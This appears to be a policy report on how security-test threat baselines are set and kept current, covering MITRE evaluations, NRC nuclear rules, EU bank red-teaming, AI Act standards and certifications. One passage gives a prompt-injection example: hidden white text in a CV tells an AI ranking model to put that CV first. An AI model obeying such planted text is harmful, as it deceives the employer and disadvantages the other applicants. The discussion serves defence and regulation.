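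The threat baseline is unusually clear, because buyers can see which attackers MITRE imitated and which of their techniques it tested. In 2024, the test included 31 techniques used by the ransomware group LockBit, 16 used by the group CL0P and 14 used by hackers linked to North Korea. MITRE changes the attackers every year, which keeps the test from going out of date as the WildList did. But results from different years can't show whether a product has improved, MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). The test also imitates a group's past attacks, and its next attack may be different.

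### Three large vendors stay out

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not enter that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said that they wanted to devote their staff to developing products. Palo Alto Networks added that it had detected 100% of techniques in the previous two rounds. A company with perfect scores has little to gain from another test and could do worse, though none of the three gave this as a reason. Techzine gives the number of participants in each round:

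| Year | Participants |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 29 |
| 2024 | 19 |
| 2025 | 11 |

Clancy accepted that taking part required a lot of work and said that MITRE might have made the 2025 test too hard. That test was the first to cover cloud services, and since 2024 MITRE had also counted the alerts each product raised. A product that raises an alert for everything will detect every attack, but the people reading the alerts will soon start ignoring them. Counting alerts made the test more realistic and high scores harder to achieve.

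Clancy also said that MITRE had let a forum lapse in which vendors helped set each test's objectives, and that it was already working to bring the forum back for 2026. Trifiletti reports that MITRE invited outsiders to join forums and advisory councils on the exercise's design, objectives and metrics. Involving vendors could improve the test, since they know which attacks their customers face. It also gives the companies being tested more influence over what MITRE measures, at a time when MITRE needs them to return.

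Some companies signed up for the 2026 round, including the security firm Field Effect (2026). But in September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others had joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British testing company SE Labs, while MITRE's evaluations faced changes. CrowdStrike and Sophos had both taken part in MITRE's 2025 round. Vendors that joined PIVOT may still take part in MITRE's evaluations, but they now have an alternative.

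### Five routes of influence

Vendors can influence a test in several ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

| Route | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the samples | Vendors' staff supplied most WildList viruses | Collect samples from users and public response teams |
| Paying for the test | The WildList's owner sold product certifications | Charge the users of the results |
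| Receiving the test early | AMTSO's standard requires notice of the test plan | Disclose settings and dates but not attacks |
| Selecting results to advertise | Vendors publicise their best MITRE figures | Require a fixed summary in every advertisement |
| Leaving | Three large vendors missed MITRE's 2025 round | Have large buyers require participation |

Payment affects a tester's incentives even if no vendor asks for a favour. Marx and Dessmann noted that the WildList's owner could sell more certificates if the test was easier to pass. They offered this as basic economics, without evidence that the owner had acted on it. They suggested that an independent body own the list and that large users of antivirus software help fund it through subscriptions. Organisers of attack competitions are in a similar position when AI laboratories sponsor the events.

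Selective advertising is possible even if the test itself is perfectly fair. MITRE's results cover many steps and several measures, and TechSpective's *MITRE Doesnt Pick Winners* (2025) observes that almost every vendor can find a figure that supports a claim of victory. Suppose ten equally good products are compared on 12 independent measures, and chance decides which one comes first on each. Then

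probability that a given product comes first at least once = 1 − 0.9^12 = 72%

On average, seven of the ten vendors could truthfully advertise a first place. After the 2025 round, a Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that vendors claiming 100% were probably showing only part of their results, using unrealistic settings or treating a learning exercise as a contest. MITRE does not rank products, which avoids a false impression of precision but leaves vendors' marketing departments to summarize the results.

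Testers cannot easily stop vendors from leaving, because a voluntary test needs participants. Bontchev hoped in 1999 that rival lists would force the WildList to improve, and when Trend Micro left the VB100, it continued to take part in tests by AV-Test and another laboratory. But competition improves tests only if the people choosing between them want accurate results. If vendors choose, a tester can also attract them with an easier test or more advance notice. Buyers could counter this by refusing products that have not been through a particular test, or a tester could buy an absent vendor's product and test it anyway. The vendor's licence may restrict such testing, so the terms that NSS Labs complained of matter to buyers as well as testers.

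## Threats defined by regulators: nuclear plants and banks

The law requires nuclear plants and large banks to take part in security tests, and it determines what those tests must cover. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an attacker that every nuclear power plant must be able to withstand. European Union law instead requires large financial firms to commission a report on who is likely to attack them, and then to have testers imitate those attacks on their working systems.

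### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

The NRC calls its threat baseline the "design basis threat" and has had one since the late 1970s. Part of it is public in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The text describes trained, dedicated attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives and are willing to die. They may have help from an employee and may come in one group or several. It also lists vehicle bombs on land and water, a threat from inside the plant, and "a cyber attack", which it doesn't describe further. It doesn't give the number of attackers.

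That number is secret, as are the exact weapons and the size of the bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that rewrote the public text after the attacks of September 2001, explains that these details are in separate documents open only to cleared people with a need to know. The NRC can update those documents without changing the rule, as long as the new details fit the public text, so the detailed baseline can change much faster than the rule. But the public text sets no minimum number of attackers, so the NRC could also lower the secret number without the public knowing.

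The NRC gathers no intelligence itself. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC used intelligence from other agencies. The NRC's threat assessment staff read those agencies' reports and databases, and wrote to the NRC's commissioners twice a year. The staff excluded any weapon or tactic that a foreign army was more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each of the others, they asked who had used it and how often, how easy it was to buy, and whether the target had been as well guarded as a nuclear plant. They gave less weight to a weapon seen only in a civil war than to one used in a stable country.

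The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had very little intelligence specific to nuclear plants, so they had to extrapolate. To decide how many attackers to assume, the commission looked at group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, and separately at the few attacks on protected sites. It considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for, rather than every conceivable attack. This keeps the baseline tied to evidence but tends to leave out new kinds of attack.

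Despite frequent reviews, the NRC had revised the baseline only twice by 2006. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993, and it strengthened several elements of the baseline after the September 2001 attacks.

### Revising the baseline after September 2001

| Step | Date | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NRC orders plants to plan for a wide range of threats, including an aircraft strike | February 2002 | 5 months |
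| NRC orders plants to meet a new baseline | April 2003 | 19 months |
| Deadline for plants to comply | October 2004 | 37 months |
| New public rule takes effect | April 2007 | 67 months |

The NRC issued orders because they were quicker than a new rule, so plants had to meet the new baseline two and a half years before it became part of the regulations.

In January 2003, NRC staff sent a draft baseline to the industry and to other government bodies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each of the 65 sites $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. The institute calculated that the industry spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements in the years after the attacks.

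The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped several of the weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners removed that weapon and one other, without giving a reason in the memorandum recording their decision. They also decided that a plant could reduce the insider threat by screening its workers.

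NRC officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and from considering which defences it was reasonable to require. GAO replied that the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that the process made it look as though the industry's idea of a reasonable burden had shaped the threat assessment, but not that the industry had dictated the baseline. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, telling Congress in testimony that the report described "inappropriate influence".

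The Department of Energy has its own baseline for sites where an attack could release radioactive material, and it used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers. Yet its baseline included weapons that the NRC's did not. Either agency may have been right, but the intelligence alone can't explain the difference, which suggests that much depended on judgement.

The NRC replied that it had consulted the industry while its staff were still analysing the intelligence, to save time after the attacks. It normally finished the analysis first and had gone back to doing so. GAO still wanted a different office to handle the industry's comments and the commissioners to write down their criteria for leaving a threat out. The NRC answered that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' judgement.

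GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. Another branch of the NRC now makes the first evaluation of comments on a proposed baseline. For the recommendation on criteria, GAO cites the 2007 rule, in which the NRC clarified that plants need not defend against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. That clarification partly addresses the recommendation, but the NRC also called detailed criteria "unduly restrictive" in the same rule, so the commissioners kept most of the discretion that had worried the auditors.

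The 2007 rule mainly turned the 2003 orders into general regulations. It stated that attackers might operate in several groups and be willing to kill or be killed, and it added waterborne bombs to the listed threats. The NRC included cyber attacks after a member of the public asked for a full assessment of them.

### Checking a baseline that nobody may see

Several members of the public argued that plants should be ready for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disagreed, citing a government report that described the attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, as well as its own statistical analysis of terrorist groups. But it would not reveal the number it had chosen, so the public could not check whether that number fitted the analysis or judge how demanding the baseline was. Secrecy denies useful information to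 attackers, but GAO observed that it had also made public concerns about security at the plants harder for the NRC to ease.

The audit offers a partial solution. GAO's investigators could read the secret drafts and the commissioners' votes, and they compared the baseline the staff first recommended with the one the commissioners approved. They wrote a classified report and a public one. Readers of the public report learned that the bomb assumed in the baseline had been made smaller after the industry objected, but not how big it was. Anyone designing a secret baseline could plan for such an audit from the start by keeping each draft, recording the reason for every change and giving a cleared auditor access to both. The weakness is delay, since this audit came out three years after the decision.

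### What private guards can be expected to defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the threat baseline as the largest attack that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The law reserves the most powerful weapons for the police and the military, so the NRC argues that it would be unreasonable to set a baseline that plants could meet only with those weapons. The government is responsible for defending against larger attacks.

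Air attack was the most disputed threat. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the rule asked for steel barriers or something similar to stop an aircraft. The NRC left air attack out of the baseline because shooting down a plane takes military weapons. It had already ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage, and its studies of some plants had found that a crash was unlikely to release enough radioactivity to harm the public. It rejected the barriers because it considered these measures sufficient.

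Critics replied that if private guards can't stop an attack, somebody else has to. Some wanted federal forces to take over. Others asked the NRC to state exactly where a plant's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC said that it had no power to bring in federal forces, that two chains of command at one plant could make the reactor less safe, and that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable.

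Under a 1987 court ruling, the NRC may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, and it said it had not done so in the 2007 rule. But that rule was based on the 2003 orders, and GAO found that individual commissioners had weighed factors such as cost and practicality when they voted on those orders. One commissioner told GAO he had supported including a weapon because he thought plants could afford to defend against it.

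The NRC's argument supports limiting what a company has to do, but not understating the threat. An authority could separate the two by keeping two documents. One would describe the attackers indicated by intelligence, and the other would specify which of them the company must stop and who is responsible for the rest. An industry could then dispute its share of the work without affecting the threat assessment.

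### Mock attacks on the plants

The NRC tests plants by staging attacks. A team of mock attackers, limited to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the baseline, tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. Both sides fire lasers instead of bullets. A test usually consists of three attacks over three days. After 2004, the NRC planned to test each site every three years instead of every eight.

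GAO's investigators watched a test at one site where some or all of the attackers got through the outer defences in all three exercises. The NRC could not confirm that the site's plan worked. The owner said it spent another $37 million over the next six months, and the site then passed a second test. This is strong evidence that live tests find problems that a check of the written plan would miss.

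The same test showed how defenders can adapt to a baseline. In two of the exercises, guards left their assigned positions once they had accounted for as many attackers as the baseline includes, although a real group might have been larger. The NRC has since approved an option to use stronger attackers in the third exercise, but only if the site volunteers and has clearly won the first two.

Other features made the tests easier for the guards than a real attack would be. Sites knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the attack usually began soon after the agreed period opened. An employee's gestures during a safety check may have given away that evening's targets. Because an exercise ended when the guards stopped the attackers, a site with strong outer defences might never have to show that its inner ones worked.

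### A new intelligence report for each bank

The European approach grew out of TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms that the European Central Bank published in 2018. It was voluntary, and central banks oversaw more than 100 tests under it in six years. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the most important firms. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced matching changes. The legal news site Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms must run a test at least every three years, and that the central bank is the responsible authority for the euro area's significant banks.

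The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They name no attackers, weapons or techniques, and instead set out a procedure:

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which critical functions to test | Bank | Within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Report on likely attackers | Outside intelligence firm | Typically about 4 weeks |
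| Attack the bank's live systems | Testers | At least 12 weeks |
| Write reports and replay the attack together | Testers and the bank's defenders | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summarise the findings and plan repairs | Bank | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

The intelligence firm studies the bank's weak points and the groups likely to exploit them. It might find that a criminal gang has been calling help desks at similar banks and talking staff into resetting passwords. The firm proposes several such scenarios, and the bank chooses at least three. One of these may be a threat that nobody has seen yet. Such a threat is harder to include under the NRC's approach, which focuses on demonstrated tactics. The authority must approve the firm's report before the testers plan their attack.

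Only a small control team inside the bank knows that a test is under way. If the defenders notice the attack, the control team tries to keep the test secret so that it can continue. When the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. A bank with a strong outer defence therefore still finds out what would happen if someone got past it, which the nuclear exercises often could not show.

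Live testing is riskier than a staged exercise because the testers could crash a payment system or expose customers' data, so the European Commission sets requirements for the people involved. The testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two other members with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. The intelligence firm must be independent of the bank, and its team can't also do defensive work for the bank. One company may supply both the intelligence and the testing if it keeps the two teams apart. A bank that uses its own employees as testers must hire outsiders for every third test, possibly only once in nine years.

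In exceptional circumstances, the rules also let a firm hire people who don't meet all these requirements if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk. This allows tests to continue when specialists are scarce, but it could also become a routine way around the standard.

The nuclear industry can influence its baseline at one central point, whereas each bank in the European system has some influence over its own baseline because it hires the intelligence firm and the testers and chooses among the scenarios. Paying the testers creates the same incentives as it does in tests of antivirus software. The main safeguard is that officials follow every stage and can reject the choice of firms, the intelligence report or the plan of attack.

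It is hard to tell how well the banks' defences hold up. The regulation requires a report and a repair plan for the authority but does not require public results, and it forbids testers to disclose results without permission. The number of tests shows that the method is workable, but not how many attacks got through.

### What AI developers would need

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven US security regimes, including the one for nuclear plants, to see what AI regulators could learn from them. They note that a company may invest too little in security when a failure would mostly hurt other people. This applies to both a radiation leak and a stolen AI model that helps criminals. But they found too little public data on security performance to say which regimes worked best. An AI regulator that copied the nuclear system would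 therefore be adopting a long-established approach with few published results.

Both methods depend on intelligence. An authority that described the attacker would need access to classified reports, as the NRC has, and some of each developer's security staff would need clearance to read the details. The European method can start with what private firms know and add the authority's general picture of threats. That may be enough for criminal groups, but a private firm is less likely to know what a foreign intelligence service is planning against a particular laboratory.

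An authority also needs the legal power to make developers take part. The strictest option that Mitch and colleagues outline would have Congress create an institute in the Commerce Department that could send in government testers and suspend a developer's operations. They expect this option to give the best protection against state attackers and to impose the highest costs. A voluntary scheme could still offer developers intelligence, staff vetting and government testers, but those with the weakest security could stay away. Legal power can also lapse, as it did in 2023 when the law behind US security rules for chemical plants expired and the agency in charge could no longer enforce them.

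The argument about private guards would come up again, because no company can be sure of stopping the attackers in RAND's top class. But it would excuse companies from fewer measures, because a laboratory can lawfully isolate its network or limit how fast data leaves a building, even though it can't hold anti-aircraft missiles. A regulator should be wary of calling such measures unreasonable just because they are expensive.

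Finding enough testers might be easier than it sounds. If a team can run four 12-week tests a year, three teams could test ten developers annually. Finding testers who resemble the attacker is harder. The smallest team the European rules allow would spend 36 person-weeks on its attack:

3 testers × 12 weeks = 36 person-weeks

RAND's class for standard operations by leading cyber powers assumes 100 people working for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 140 times the effort in the test. Leg-ups make up part of the difference by letting testers skip the slowest steps. Even so, passing a test of this size would show that a developer could stop a capable criminal group, but not much about whether it could stop a state.

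A nuclear or banking model may also not suit AI at all. Attackers have to turn up in person to storm a power plant, and they may die if they fail. Someone attacking an AI agent can work from another country and try again after a thousand failures, so a baseline that gives only the size of the group would leave out the number of attempts. The NRC could study hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, whereas attacks on AI agents have a short history and their methods change quickly. A live test of an AI laboratory could also do harm if the testers copied a model's real weights, so they would do better to target a decoy file of the same size.

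Three years may also be too long between tests. A bank that used all the time allowed would take more than a year to go from the authority's notice to a repair plan, and its intelligence report could be nearly three years old before it needed another. If the cost of an attack halved every eight months, which is an assumption, an operation that cost $10 million at one test would cost about $440,000 by the next. A rule for AI developers could keep the three-year test as a minimum and require a new intelligence report whenever a developer releases a much more capable model or the authority learns of a new kind of attack.

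## Laws that fix an edition and certificates that are revised often

The authorities that oversee nuclear plants and banks can change the attacker assumed in a security test without changing the law. Many other laws leave the technical detail to one edition of an outside standard. When a new edition comes out, the law still refers to the old one until officials act.

### How EU law ties itself to an edition

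Since 1985, EU product legislation has set out essential requirements and left the details to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard and assesses the result. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A product made to the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. *Article 40* of the EU's AI Act extends this presumption to high-risk AI systems, but only as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements.

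A citation gives the standard's number and year. Suppose the Commission cites a 2027 edition, and CEN publishes a new one in 2030. The 2027 edition keeps its legal effect until the Commission changes the citation. A company that switches to the 2030 edition may be safer, but it can't rely on the presumption, so a cautious legal department may well tell the engineers to stay with the 2027 edition.

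### Article 15 and a hidden line in a CV

The AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. If an employer uses an AI system to rank job applications, an applicant could add a line in white text telling the model to put their CV first. This would be an indirect prompt injection delivered in a CV instead of an email.

Article 15 of the act requires the system to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The safeguards must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must also deal with poisoned training data, poisoned components that someone else trained, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list doesn't name prompt injection, although the general duty clearly covers the CV. The article doesn't specify a type of attacker, a number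 of attempts or an acceptable success rate, so it will go out of date slowly, but an employer can't use it to judge whether a defence is good enough.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) is meant to supply the details. It describes how the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) should identify vulnerabilities and threats, choose measures and test them. The chapter on measures follows Article 15 closely and has only about a page on threats to generative AI. But the draft does define indirect prompt injection, and its chapter on testing covers red teaming, what the attacker is assumed to know, the events that trigger a new test, and acceptance criteria.

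A threat baseline would have to settle most of those points, but the draft starts from threats the provider identifies. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Two makers of CV-ranking systems could therefore prepare for different attackers and both follow the standard. The draft's passage on how threats evolve is in an annex of non-binding guidance.

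The Commission's checklist for assessing standards may also favour fixed tests, because officials will ask whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These criteria suit products such as crash helmets, but an adaptive attack is harder to reproduce. A standard could address this by fixing the number of attempts, the computing power and the attacker's knowledge, while leaving the attack itself open. Under the same checklist, requirements should apply to the product and not to a company's competence. That could rule out a minimum level of experience for testers, which the EU's rules for banks require.

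### A late standard delays the law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After the standards bodies miss the deadline, the Commission moves it to August 2025, and they miss that too |
| 7 May 2026 | prEN 18282 goes out for comment, more than eight months late |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes a law postponing the duties for high-risk systems |
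| October 2026 | The first of the requested standards comes out, on quality management |
| 12 January 2027 | Listed publication date for prEN 18282 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 starts to apply to standalone high-risk systems, such as CV ranking |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 starts to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

Most of these dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The listed publication date for prEN 18282 may slip because CEN and CENELEC's national members still have to vote on the final text. The Commission must then assess and cite the standard before it has any legal effect.

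When the duty begins for CV-ranking systems, the draft that went out for comment will be almost 19 months old. At its current monthly pace, MITRE could publish 18 releases of ATLAS in that time. The drafters can add new attacks after the comment period, but large changes may require another consultation.

The delay has already postponed some protection. Employers' systems were originally due to come under Article 15 in August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the date was moved partly to give companies access to standards before the requirements took effect. Danish Standards also runs the secretariat of the group writing prEN 18282. A law that depends on a standard can therefore fail to protect people because the standard is late, even before the standard can go out of date.

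ETSI worked faster on EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a British code of practice from January 2025, and ETSI published it around the end of that year. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and it provides for regular reviews of threat models. But the Commission didn't ask ETSI for standards under the AI Act, so following EN 304 223 does not give a company the presumption of conformity. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a campaign group's investigation of AI standard-setting, says the EU reportedly left ETSI out because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

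### A 2020 text for defence contractors

US federal rules also fix the edition. Under 1 CFR 51.1, an agency that adopts an outside publication in a regulation adopts only the approved edition, not later revisions. To adopt a new edition, the agency has to amend the regulation.

The Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification mainly uses NIST SP 800-171 to check whether contractors protect sensitive government information. NIST published Revision 3 of that document in May 2024, but the department's final rule for the programme, issued that October, named Revision 2, which dates from February 2020. The department explained that companies needed time to prepare for new requirements and assessors needed time to prepare to check them. It planned to adopt Revision 3 through a later rule.

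An older contract clause had avoided this problem by referring to whichever revision was current when the department invited bids, so Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts automatically. In early May 2024, shortly before Revision 3 came out, the department fixed that clause at Revision 2 as well. A reference that updates itself is therefore useful only if the people who have to comply can keep up with the revisions.

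Under the 2024 rule, many more contracts require outside certification from November 2026, and each certificate lasts three years. A contractor certified that month could rely on the certificate until November 2029, when Revision 2 would be almost ten years old. Many of its controls age slowly, which makes its age less of a problem. Limiting who can log in, for example, will be as useful in 2029 as it was in 2020, whereas a ten-year-old list of prompt injections would be nearly worthless.

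### Where US work on agent standards stands

No US agency can yet adopt an edition of a federal standard for AI agents, because work on one is at an early stage. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, began with the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January. CAISI asked how threats to agents had changed, how they were likely to evolve, and how safeguards might need to change in response. It also asked how to patch an agent after release. Comments closed on 9 March.

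According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), CAISI then launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and scheduled April meetings on barriers to AI adoption. Another part of NIST asked for comments on how an agent should prove its identity and permissions. In November, NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks gave agents their own index. This provides names for the attacks a standard might cover but sets no requirements.

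NIST's guidance does not bind companies, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that it often influences procurement standards and what regulators expect. The firm tells clients that engaging early may let them help shape the standards before these affect purchasing and supervision. This is normal legal advice, and it helps explain why companies with lawyers tend to be well represented when a standard is drafted.

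### The case for a fixed edition

A fixed text lets a company know what it has to do and plan for it. The Commission says its focus in standardisation is legal certainty. A small firm that builds a CV-ranking system can buy one document, follow it and show an inspector that it did so. If the requirements changed every month, the firm might never finish complying, and a court would have to work out which version applied on the day of an attack.

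A fixed edition also keeps the law under public control. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards (those written at the European Commission's request to support a law) as part of EU law. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission argues that a standard gains this status only when the Commission cites it. Member states and the European Parliament can then object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. If a citation automatically followed the latest edition, a private committee could change companies' legal duties without any of these checks.

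### Ways to let the baseline move

Legislators can avoid naming an edition by requiring protection in line with the "state of the art". Article 8 of the AI Act does this in part by requiring providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. The duty then rises as defences improve, without anyone amending the law. But companies learn what the duty required only after something goes wrong. If an applicant hijacks the CV-ranking system with a method published three months earlier, lawyers can argue either way about whether the state of the art already included a defence.

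The presumption of conformity weakens this approach. A company that uses the cited standard can rely on a text from a particular year, while other companies have to keep up with the state of the art. The older the standard gets, the more attractive it becomes to companies that want to do less. As a safeguard, Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities demand action on a system that complies with the law but still presents a risk, though only once they know about the risk.

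A standard could instead keep its procedures in a stable main text and its list of attacks in an annex that an authority updates separately. The procedures might stay the same for five years while the annex changes every quarter. US agencies already have to follow a similar arrangement for software flaws, under a CISA directive that refers to a list CISA keeps up to date. In the EU, the main difficulty would be deciding who may change the annex. If the standards committee controlled it, the problem of public control would return. The law could instead give control to a public body and limit its powers, for example by letting it add attacks but not loosen the pass mark.

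If each citation expired after three years unless the Commission renewed it, an old baseline could not stay in place through neglect. But the EU's AI standards have missed two deadlines, and if a replacement came a year late, companies would have no standard to rely on for that year. Letting the Commission extend a citation once, with published reasons, would reduce this risk.

Transition periods, during which both the old and the new edition count, make changes easier for companies but add to the age of the baseline. So does the life of a certificate:

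greatest age of the baseline = delay before publication + life of the edition + transition period + life of the certificate

The delay starts when the drafters stop adding threats. The sum is for a company that gets its certificate on the last day the old edition is valid and keeps the certificate until it expires. All the numbers below are invented.

| Months | Slow scheme | Quarterly scheme | Quarterly scheme, shorter certificates |
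|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before publication | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Life of the edition | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| Transition period | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Life of the certificate | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| Greatest age of the baseline | 96 | 19 | 13 |

The certificate's life accounts for most of the 19 months in the quarterly scheme. Revising the standard every month would reduce the total only to 17 months, whereas halving the certificate's life would reduce it to 13. A buyer who sees that a standard is "updated quarterly" should therefore also ask when the assessor last tested the product.

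### Certificates that change within months

Private certification schemes can revise their requirements without a vote by national bodies or a citation in an official journal. HITRUST, an American organisation best known for certifying the security of healthcare companies, advertises the speed of its revisions. HITRUST's *AI is Accelerating Threats. Assurance has to Keep Up* describes how the organisation adjusts its requirements using threat intelligence, vulnerability research and data on real attacks. For AI systems, it also draws on MITRE ATLAS.

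HITRUST lists the information it uses but gives no rule for deciding when a new attack justifies a new requirement, so outsiders can't check whether its changes follow from that information.

HITRUST's main evidence is that 99.62% of the environments it has certified were "breach-free", which implies a breach rate of 0.38%. The figure covers HITRUST's certificates in general, so it is weak evidence for the newer AI certificate. HITRUST also gives no rate for similar organisations without a certificate. Companies that pay for a demanding assessment and pass it were probably more careful than average to begin with.

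Even with a comparison group, it would be hard to show that frequent updates help. If they halved the breach rate from 0.76% to 0.38%, 1,000 certified environments would have about four breaches instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. HITRUST could test the claim better by reporting how many breaches involved attacks that its requirements didn't yet cover, and how long it then took to add requirements for them.

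HITRUST sells the certification, and firms it has approved sell the assessments, so more frequent changes can mean more work for both. By contrast, AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance against harm caused by AI agents and uses outside auditors. The company revises the standard every quarter. Its quarterly red teaming matters more than the revisions, because a product with a year-old certificate will still have faced recent attacks, whereas European banks may go three years between tests.

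Insurance could improve the incentives. An auditor gets paid whether or not the certified agent is later hijacked, but an insurer loses money if its requirements miss a common attack. Claims would also give the insurer data on losses, which catalogues of attacks lack. The incentive works only if whoever writes the standard bears a real share of the losses. A company that earns a commission and passes the risk to other insurers has more to gain from selling policies than from improving the standard.

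An insurer's requirements will also reflect what it has to pay for. If a policy excludes attacks by foreign governments, the insurer has no financial reason to include them in the baseline. The best test of AIUC-1 would be whether certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than similar agents without a certificate. The scheme began only in 2025, so it will take years to collect a useful record of losses.

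### Who writes the EU's AI standards

It is harder to find out who shapes the EU's AI standards than which company runs a private scheme. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, develops the standards but does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they took part.

| Background | People | Share |
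|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, four of them for Microsoft and four for IBM. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as over 200. If there were exactly 200, the campaigners missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies could then have made up between 39% of the committee, if none of the 57 worked for them, and 68%, if all of them did.

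In January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry experts were still the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or industry's experts may have been less likely to answer the questionnaire. The "independents" might also include consultants, who don't have to reveal their clients. Outsiders can't easily check, because the results are on a platform for committee members.

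Headcounts also miss some kinds of influence. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company that has an internal policy can offer it as the first text. If that policy becomes the standard, the company already complies. These accounts concern the committee in general and don't show that anyone weakened the cybersecurity draft.

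The Commission replied that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also pointed out that a small-business association leads a working group, that a trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and that the EU funds such organisations to take part. For example, the consumer group ANEC receives about €1.4 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

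Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that on 25 November the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

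### Disclosing an interest without excluding the expert

The campaigners wanted standards committees to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committees of expertise they need. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to requiring members to disclose them.

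*AI Security Priorities* discloses its contributors' conflicts of interest but does not exclude those contributors from the work. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market, that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings, and that two of the three authors from Irregular own shares in the company. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and several recommendations on agents could expand its market too.

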